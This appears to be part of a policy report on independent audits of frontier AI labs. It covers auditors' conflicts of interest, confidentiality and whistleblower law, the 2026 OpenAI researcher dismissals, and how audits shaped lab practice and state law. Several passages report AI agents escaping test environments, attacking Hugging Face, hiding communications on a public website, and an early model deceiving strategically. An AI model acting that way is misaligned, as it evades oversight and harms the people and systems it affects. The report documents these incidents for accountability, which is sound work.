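Charnock and colleagues accept that agreements should limit the risks to a lab's security, intellectual property and legal position, but warn that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. Control over notes is perhaps the most worrying, because a lab could use it before there is a draft to redact. If an evaluator has to leave behind the notes on a troubling transcript, the final report may omit the transcript without any visible deletion. The lab could keep the notes on its premises for security and still let the evaluator consult them until the report is finished.

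## Personal conflicts of interest and duties to a former employer

An auditor with good access and fair publication terms can still misjudge a lab for personal reasons. Former employees have more such reasons than most people, and some also have legal duties to the company that limit what they can say about it.

### How personal ties could bias a finding

A former employee who still holds shares in the lab they are auditing has an incentive to be lenient, because they lose money if a bad finding lowers the share price. An auditor who holds shares in a rival has the opposite incentive. For example, someone who left Anthropic with shares and now assesses OpenAI could gain if a harsh report sent customers to Anthropic.

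Hoping for a job at the lab also tends to make auditors lenient, though less reliably. Some auditors do move to labs. Mikita Balesni, for example, left Apollo for OpenAI. An auditor who wants to make a similar move may avoid offending a future manager. But labs also like to hire people who find flaws their own staff missed, so an ambitious auditor might look hard for problems and then describe them gently.

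Friendships with people at a lab usually make an auditor kinder to it, but they can have the opposite effect if the lab treats a friend badly. OpenAI dismissed Balesni about six weeks before announcing that Apollo would assess it. At the same time, it dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, which is now also assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that the dismissals affected anyone's judgement, but they could make an assessor less willing to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

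A grievance makes auditors harsher, but it may also lead them to search places that a contented colleague would ignore. It can therefore help an audit if someone else checks the results. It does more damage in interviews and judgements about motive, which are hard to repeat.

An auditor's public reputation can bias a finding in either direction. An auditor who has spent years warning of disaster will find it awkward to report that a model is fairly safe, and one who used to reassure the public on a lab's behalf has the opposite problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher on Apollo's board, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, so a reassuring report from Apollo would be a little awkward for him.

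Earlier responsibility for the system under audit is perhaps the hardest of these ties for auditors to notice in themselves. Someone who designed a monitor knows what it was supposed to catch and may never think to test whether it does. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. If he joined an auditor and reviewed one of those models, he would be assessing his own work. He also left in protest, so he would have reasons to be too kind and reasons to be too harsh, and a reader could not tell which had shaped his findings more.

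### What a bad finding could cost a shareholder

Suppose a former researcher holds 20,000 shares in a listed lab, each worth $100:

value of the holding = 20,000 × $100 = $2,000,000

If the audit finds something that cuts the share price by 10%, the researcher loses:

$2,000,000 × 0.10 = $200,000

An auditor who holds 20,000 shares in a former employer would lose $200,000 if a finding lowered the share price by $10. That could easily be a year's salary at a nonprofit. Few audit findings would move the price so much, but even a 5% chance of that drop gives an expected loss of $10,000, which is a lot to lose over the wording of a report. An auditor with 50 shares would lose at most $500 and would probably not think about it.

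The loss would matter more if the shares made up most of the researcher's wealth. If investors welcome a finding that worries safety researchers, such as evidence that a model speeds up AI research, a shareholder has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Former Anthropic staff had few chances to sell their shares until the company listed in November 2026. They can now sell on the open market after any lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a period after a listing, commonly up to six months. An auditor that recruits someone from Anthropic can therefore reasonably ask them to sell, which would have been a harder request a year earlier.

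The listing also made confidential knowledge much easier to profit from. American securities fraud law already applied to private shares, but hardly anyone could trade them. Now an assessor who learns that a big training run has failed could profit within minutes. The law forbids people to trade on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

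Someone who agrees to keep information confidential and then trades on it can be liable even if they are not an employee. This rule would apply to the METR team working inside Anthropic. A former employee who knows about an unreleased model also cannot trade until the information becomes public or too old to matter. Passing the information to a friend who trades can be illegal too.

Draft reports become sensitive for the same reason. About two weeks before the listing, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If the shares had already been trading, nobody who had read the draft could have traded them until publication. An auditor of a listed lab therefore needs a list of shares that its staff may not trade, and it should publish its findings to everyone at once, without briefing donors first.

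That list should include the lab's rivals. In 2024 a jury found a drug company's employee liable for insider trading for buying options in a similar company after learning that his own employer was about to be sold. By the same reasoning, an assessor could be liable for trading Anthropic's shares based on something learned at OpenAI.

### What former staff may not say

Employees of AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it usually continues after they leave. It can cover almost anything non-public, including facts of no commercial value. This creates a problem for auditors who hire former staff for their inside knowledge. A former employee who tells a new colleague to ask for the logs of a monitor the public doesn't know about may already be breaking the agreement. A lab that wants a good audit could waive the duty in writing for that purpose, and would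 lose little by doing so.

Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method would probably qualify. It is less clear that a skipped safety test would, since a competitor gains little from knowing about it. The act also protects anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Former staff and outside auditors can both rely on this protection, but it doesn't let them publish the secret.

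These duties also apply when former staff audit other companies. A former Anthropic engineer who assesses OpenAI may know that Anthropic solved one of OpenAI's problems two years ago but not be allowed to explain how.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover statements that are true and already public. It is the worst of these restrictions for an auditor because it can prohibit publishing a critical conclusion at all, whereas a confidentiality agreement mainly limits the evidence a report can include.

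### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

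Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some of which Altman had signed. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released people from existing clauses unless the promise was mutual. That exception left some people bound, and senior staff are usually the ones with the bargaining power to get a mutual promise.

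Beth Barnes, who founded the auditor METR, wrote in 2024 that she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, and that the company had since emailed her to say it would release her from it. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to reduce any conflict with METR's work. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

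While the clauses were secret, an outsider could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or had signed a promise not to criticise it. This was most worrying when the former employee had moved to a job in which the public relied on them to judge the labs. Auditors can easily address the problem by stating that they have signed nothing that limits criticism of any lab. If most auditors did this, those who did not would stand out.

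In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked AI companies to stop making such agreements. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Laws passed since then protect reports to regulators more than reports to independent organisations.

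### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for frontier labs. It bars labs from punishing "covered employees" for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

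Whistleblower protection under SB 53 depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside auditors, so a researcher who tells METR about a hidden danger has weaker protection than one who tells the attorney general.

The act's definition of a covered employee also does not mention outside auditors or former employees. Someone fired for making a protected report can still sue, but protection is less certain for a person who first speaks up a year after leaving. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. European Union law is also broader, because its general whistleblower directive covers former workers and contractors,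 and the AI Act applies that directive to breaches of its own rules.

Federal law protects employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but no federal statute protects every private employee who reports a danger. Drew's claim in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that federal rules already stop companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing is therefore too broad. Anthropic is a listed company, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its employees when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which might include an auditor's staff. But the report would have to concern fraud, such as a false statement to investors about safety, and not only a dangerous model.

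The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. As introduced, it would cover independent contractors as well as employees, forbid retaliation after someone has left, and prevent employers from removing these rights by contract. It does not appear to have become law.

The labs also have internal policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises no retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith or take part in an investigation, and offers ways to report anonymously. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, advises staff not to rely on company commitments alone and to consult their own lawyer before escalating a serious concern. This is good advice because the company that makes the promise also decides, at least at first, whether a concern was raised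 in good faith.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that only two days earlier OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors.

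OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further specifics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

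The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. It describes a different situation for each of them:

- **Korbak** dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work as the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
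- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. The letter says that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

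Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said rumours were circulating about a shared board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them. In their first interview, on 23 October, Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*).

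The two accounts disagree mainly about what the rules allowed. The letter accepts that Korbak and Balesni communicated closely with outsiders, and OpenAI had itself brought METR in. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the relevant ones were still being written. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the policies that applied in August, without revealing anything about the three people or what they shared. Until then, outsiders have a short statement from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect, and a longer one from the three people, who have just lost their jobs.

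If the letter is accurate, Wang's case fits OpenAI's explanation least well, because it involves no outside organisation. OpenAI used one phrase for all three dismissals, which made it hard to tell whether it had one complaint or several.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals concern its own employees, and it later chose METR as an assessor in November. METR had also published its findings about the Hugging Face attack more than a month before the dismissals. But the case raises the difficult question of what any auditor should do with information that an employee may not have had permission to share. The employee may lose their job if the auditor uses it, but leaving it out may make the report wrong.

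### What the dismissals did to contact with auditors

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work with METR, but it gave auditors narrower access than Altman had promised, allowing Apollo's assessors to speak only to staff on an approved list. The fact that this restriction followed the dismissals does not prove that they caused it, and OpenAI may have wanted such a list anyway.

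An approved list meets one of the researchers' requests, which was for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees on the list now know that they can talk to Apollo, and NPR reported that assessors can ask to add others. Clear rules like these are better than an unwritten custom that managers can reinterpret later.

But a list of names only identifies who may talk. Korbak was OpenAI's official contact for METR and, by his account, still lost his job over how he handled that role. An engineer on Apollo's list could reasonably conclude that approval offers little protection and keep to harmless topics. Staff also need to know what they may discuss, and that they will not lose their jobs over an honest mistake.

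Under US securities law, a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A lab could offer a similar protection by promising not to punish anyone for answering an auditor's questions within the agreed scope of an audit, unless they acted for personal gain or meant to cause harm. The promise would be stronger in the lab's contract with the auditor than in a staff policy, because the lab could not change the contract alone.

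### Disclosure, recusal and mixed teams

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a personal tie, but it leaves readers to judge how much the tie matters, and they may judge badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from auditing an AI model, but auditors should not assume that disclosing a conflict makes it harmless.

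Recusal, or keeping a person out of a particular audit, works well for shares and earlier responsibility because both are easy to establish. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires it for anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Transluce requires it for staff and board members who work for the developer or have a "significant" financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. For other conflicts, such as past employment, Transluce can recuse the person or have someone check their work more closely.

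Both rules require recusal for a stake in the company under evaluation but not for a stake in its rivals, so someone with $2 million of Anthropic shares could evaluate OpenAI without breaking either rule. Transluce says it will publish information relevant to conflicts of interest alongside its results, and its managers could still choose to recuse the person. A firm rule on stakes in rivals would be easy to add, and the listing makes it more urgent because the shares now have a price that moves every day.

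Recusal is less practical for friendships, because the field is so small that an auditor that excluded everyone with a friend at the lab might have nobody left to do the work. A mixed team is usually better. A former insider can suggest which records to request and explain what they mean, while colleagues without ties to the lab interpret the evidence and write the conclusions. Someone would still need to question the insider's choice of records, since a loyal former employee could steer the team away from a problem even without writing any of the report.

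### Cooling-off periods and the rules for accountants

OpenAI's November protocols include a section on conflicts and cooling-off periods, and its agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI screen assessors for conflicts of interest. Checking for conflicts is sensible, but it is odd for the audited company to do it. OpenAI has a strong reason to object to an assessor who holds Anthropic shares, but much less reason to object to one biased in its favor. The auditor or an independent body would be a better judge.

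The table compares the detailed rules that bind American accountants with those that AI auditors have published.

| Situation | US rule for accountants who audit a listed company | Published rule of an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the audit team owns the client's shares | Not allowed in any amount, including through a spouse or dependant | Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest; Transluce recuses those with a significant one |
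| A former employee of the client joins the auditor | Must stay out of any audit of the period when they worked for the client | Transluce staff must report potential conflicts and may face recusal or extra scrutiny |
| A member of the audit team seeks a job with the client | Must report it and leave the audit until the talks end | None found |
| A member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a top finance officer | The firm cannot audit the client if the person worked on its audit in the year before the new audit began | None found |
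| The same partner leads the audit for years | Must hand over after five years and stay away for five more | None found |

The SEC's rule for auditors who used to work for the client is the most useful one for AI audits. It has no fixed waiting period. A former finance manager can help audit the client's accounts for the years after leaving, but not for the years when the manager helped prepare them. The SEC was evidently more worried about people checking their own work than about loyalty to a former employer.

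Labs would need to adapt the rule from financial auditing, because accounts close at the end of the year but an AI system can stay in use for longer. A monitor built in 2025 may still be running in 2027, and a fixed cooling-off period would let former staff audit their own work once the period ended. They should therefore never audit a model, test or safeguard that they built or approved, however long ago they left. They could audit newer systems fairly soon after leaving, while their knowledge of the company was still fresh.

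A waiting period works much better for people moving from the auditor to the lab than for those moving the other way. An assessor who knows they can't join the lab for a year has less reason to please it. Such a waiting period is hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids most contracts that restrict where people can work. In the leading case, in 2008, the state's supreme court struck down an agreement that barred a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from doing similar work for his recent clients for 18 months after he left.

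The federal rule for accountants avoids this difficulty because it doesn't stop anyone from taking a job, but makes the accounting firm lose the client. If AI auditors copied it, though, a lab could get rid of a troublesome auditor by hiring one of its assessors. Because so few organisations can do this work, that would be an easy way to escape a harsh report. A statute that makes the individual wait before taking the job, like the one for senior bank examiners, would avoid both problems.

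## How findings change policy and lab practice

Auditors cannot order a lab to change anything, so someone else has to act on their findings. When a change does follow, it is often hard to show that the audit caused it. The evidence is clearest when auditors advise a lab privately and both sides later publish what came of the advice.

### METR's advice on gpt-oss

METR's October 2025 account of its gpt-oss review is the most detailed record of this kind. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to test whether a malicious user could get it to the level the company calls "High" in biology or computer security. METR and other outsiders checked whether the retraining was a realistic worst case.

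OpenAI limited METR to suggesting additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's abilities. The suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, then questioned OpenAI's researchers. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

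Several of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had outscored the experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could decide whether a later model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on it, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the original version had overstated their performance. OpenAI also used o3 to insert errors into procedures, then trained gpt-oss on the altered procedures.

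| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Requests for information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11, for a total of eight. OpenAI reported nine in its model card for gpt-oss. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR counted as partially addressed.

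That recommendation was for OpenAI to set out clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not reveal them. OpenAI had improved its measurement of the danger, but outsiders still could not judge whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

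METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked for one material edit, which was to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft from METR's discussion of the missing criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the edit removed evidence where readers most needed it, about the urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully adopted.

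There is strong evidence that outside advice changed OpenAI's tests, because the company said so and gave reasons for what it rejected. METR's share of the credit is less certain, since other reviewers may have made the same suggestions. There is no sign that the advice changed the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its High capability threshold, and it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

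### Advice that appears in a system card

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early checkpoint and found that it deceived people strategically at high rates. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic later released a different checkpoint.

Anthropic would probably have fixed the model without Apollo's audit. It wrote that its own tests of similar checkpoints had found much the same behaviour. It blamed the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions and said it had since reduced the problem.

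Publication was still useful because readers learned how badly an intermediate version had behaved and that an outside group had objected to it. Other labs and auditors learned what to look for. However, the lab writes the system card and can leave out advice it would rather not discuss.

### Changes after the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened its monitoring and its rules for alerts. The order of events suggests that METR and Redwood's investigation did not prompt these steps.

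When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. METR and Redwood published their findings weeks later, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and planned fixes. The attack itself and OpenAI's own inquiry probably explain most of the new rules, although the expectation of an outside report may have sped them up.

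The investigation also had little visible effect on what OpenAI released next. METR and Redwood could explain the attack largely because the agents reasoned in readable text. Eight days after their report, OpenAI released a new flagship model that was harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned" about the model. Koch et al. note that two days before the release, OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". A single launch proves little, but a lab can add a rule about alerts more easily than it can delay a product.

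### The press

Reporters can force a lab to discuss something it has kept quiet. On 4 September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German website as a message board in May and that company officials had known for weeks. Sam Altman responded to criticism of such delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

The evidence that outside scrutiny prompted OpenAI's response is fairly good in this case, because the company had time to disclose the incident but spoke about it only after outside researchers and reporters found it. The press was even more effective in 2024, when OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses within days of Vox's reporting. Both stories concerned a simple fact that the company could not easily defend. Reporters would find it much harder to write a headline about an auditor's finding that monitoring is weaker than it appears,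 with the examples redacted.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that they were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the post had more than 115 million views. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so far fewer people will have read it closely.

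Coxon's claims were more limited than many of the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. This was a judgement from experience, not an audit, and nobody outside could repeat it. But to make it, he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

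METR's Hugging Face report, published 13 days before Coxon resigned, contained far more evidence. Irwin found Congress largely occupied with other things nine days after the report came out. This was partly because the Senate was on recess until 14 September.

Attention rose sharply after the resignation. Four days later, Dario Amodei published the essay in which he promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. The resignation may have prompted the essay, but Amodei could also have been responding to the German website story, which had broken in the same fortnight, or to the summer's attacks, which were still in the news. He could also have been planning the essay for months.

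On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council with other former insiders. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. A former employee can get officials to ask companies about the risk, but the officials need something like an audit to check the answers.

### Testimony to the Senate

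Auditors gave senators that kind of evidence in September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, was due to brief senators privately on 16 September. On 30 September, a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a public hearing on "rogue AI". The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation. The senators therefore heard about events inside OpenAI mainly from people who did not work there.

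METR's president, Chris Painter, told the U.S. Senate what METR's investigators had found. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. About 12% of them (roughly 1,200) therefore communicated with one another, and about 7% (roughly 700) attacked Hugging Face. Painter also corrected the impression that the break-in was the agents' main purpose, calling it an "offshoot" of a more ambitious effort.

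Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, concentrated on what might come next. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he made three main recommendations:

- independent evaluations throughout a model's development
- stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment
- protection of people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning

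In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) supported the case for urgency with a test of how much Claude could speed up the code for training a small model. The speed-up was threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He was probably referring to o3, which Apollo had studied with OpenAI. When asked for a remedy, he said that a second model could be trained to interpret such text, but called this "a very brittle solution".

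Senators might have missed a connection between two of the witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified as head of the AI Futures Project, is also a director of Apollo, so he and Hobbhahn were not entirely independent. Hobbhahn's recommendations would also increase demand for evaluations and monitoring tools, which Apollo sells. His advice may well be right, and Apollo's commercial interest would be a poor reason to ignore it, but senators should have known about that interest.

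The senators at the hearing did not reach a consensus. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, while Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked.

Some later steps resemble what witnesses and senators asked for. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, released a week after the hearing. Andy Kim had complained at the hearing that the public might never learn of many AI incidents. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration's new AI task force had ordered work on incident reporting and a report on AI risks, including loss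 of control. There is no clear evidence that the hearing caused either step. METR's figures and Apollo's observations did reach federal lawmakers, but they do not appear to have passed a law on audits by early December.

### Whether audits produced the new state laws

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill had cleared the legislature by 29 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Neither the attack nor the investigation can have caused the law, because Hugging Face didn't announce the attack until 16 July.

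The link between incidents and legislation is less clear in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that the state Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 before a committee hearing on 1 July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September along with a companion bill, AB 1405, and said that "recent incidents" had reinforced the need for safeguards. Those incidents may have made the bill easier to sign, but it was proposed before they happened.

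Proposals to require outside audits in California go back at least to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them yearly. A draft report by an expert panel then recommended independent evaluation. According to LAist, Scott Wiener, the senator behind the vetoed bill, was considering which of the panel's recommendations to add to SB 53. Years of argument about audits seem to have influenced these bills more than the findings of any one audit. Former lab staff such as Miles Brundage contributed to that argument, but so did many people who had never worked at a lab.

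### What the rules require

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires of outside checks | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators; no audit required | In force since January 2026 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers disclose how they manage risk; no audit required | From January 2027 | Law |
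| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit for large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria for verification organisations; a register of auditors | Register by 1 January 2029 | Law |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Since August 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
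| White House Accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and their reports on new models must disclose how much outsiders were involved. A lab that used no outsiders could probably comply by saying so. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois act's annual audit a notable difference from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification.

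The Illinois audit is narrow. The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, then writes a report that describes any failure to comply and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, governance and the lab's internal use of its models. But the lab writes the framework, so it could follow a weak one and still pass. The audit would still improve on the gpt-oss review in one respect, because an auditor judging whether OpenAI followed its own risk thresholds would presumably need to see them.

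Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives companies time to prepare. The delay is long for this field, but auditors also need time to prepare.

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring audits of frontier models. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Once the state's register of auditors exists, unregistered people may not conduct "covered" audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines these as checks of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. METR's work inside Anthropic would probably fall outside that definition, because METR is assessing danger rather than legal compliance.

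The bill in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" and to give the audited company a report with the audit's scope, results and supporting documents. Such standards hardly exist yet for frontier models, so whoever writes the first ones to win wide recognition will have considerable influence over what the law requires.

The European code comes closest to a general duty to let outsiders test models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed in this way, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. Auditors are scarce, so companies could use the second exception often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

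The White House Accord has the nearest deadline and the least legal force. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI and Anthropic already have assessors at work, so the deadline will mainly affect the other four. A company could meet the commitment with a team that spends months in its offices or with a brief review of its documents, so the public will need to know which kind of audit each company chose.

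In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not published it and that smaller labs were unhappy. While the framework remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following it.

### Customers and insurers

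Customers and insurers could demand changes from a lab without waiting for a law, as Brundage hopes they will. However, there seems to be no public case of an insurer raising a frontier lab's premium, or a large customer cancelling a contract, because of an independent audit. Such decisions are usually private, so some may have gone unreported.

Governments are also large customers. StateScoop reports that California now requires companies seeking state AI contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. These requirements are reasonable for a state that uses AI to answer residents' questions, but they do not mention models that evade their developers' control. Pressure from customers has not been shown to make labs address that danger.

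### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write their own standards through a new safety body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would operate without government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that AI companies had discussed auditing each other.

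Rival labs would make expert auditors because they know how frontier models are trained, and each has a commercial reason to find the others' mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025 by testing each other's public models and publishing the results. But companies that inspect each other may become lenient, and all of them benefit from standards they can easily meet. They would also be reluctant to show a competitor their training methods.

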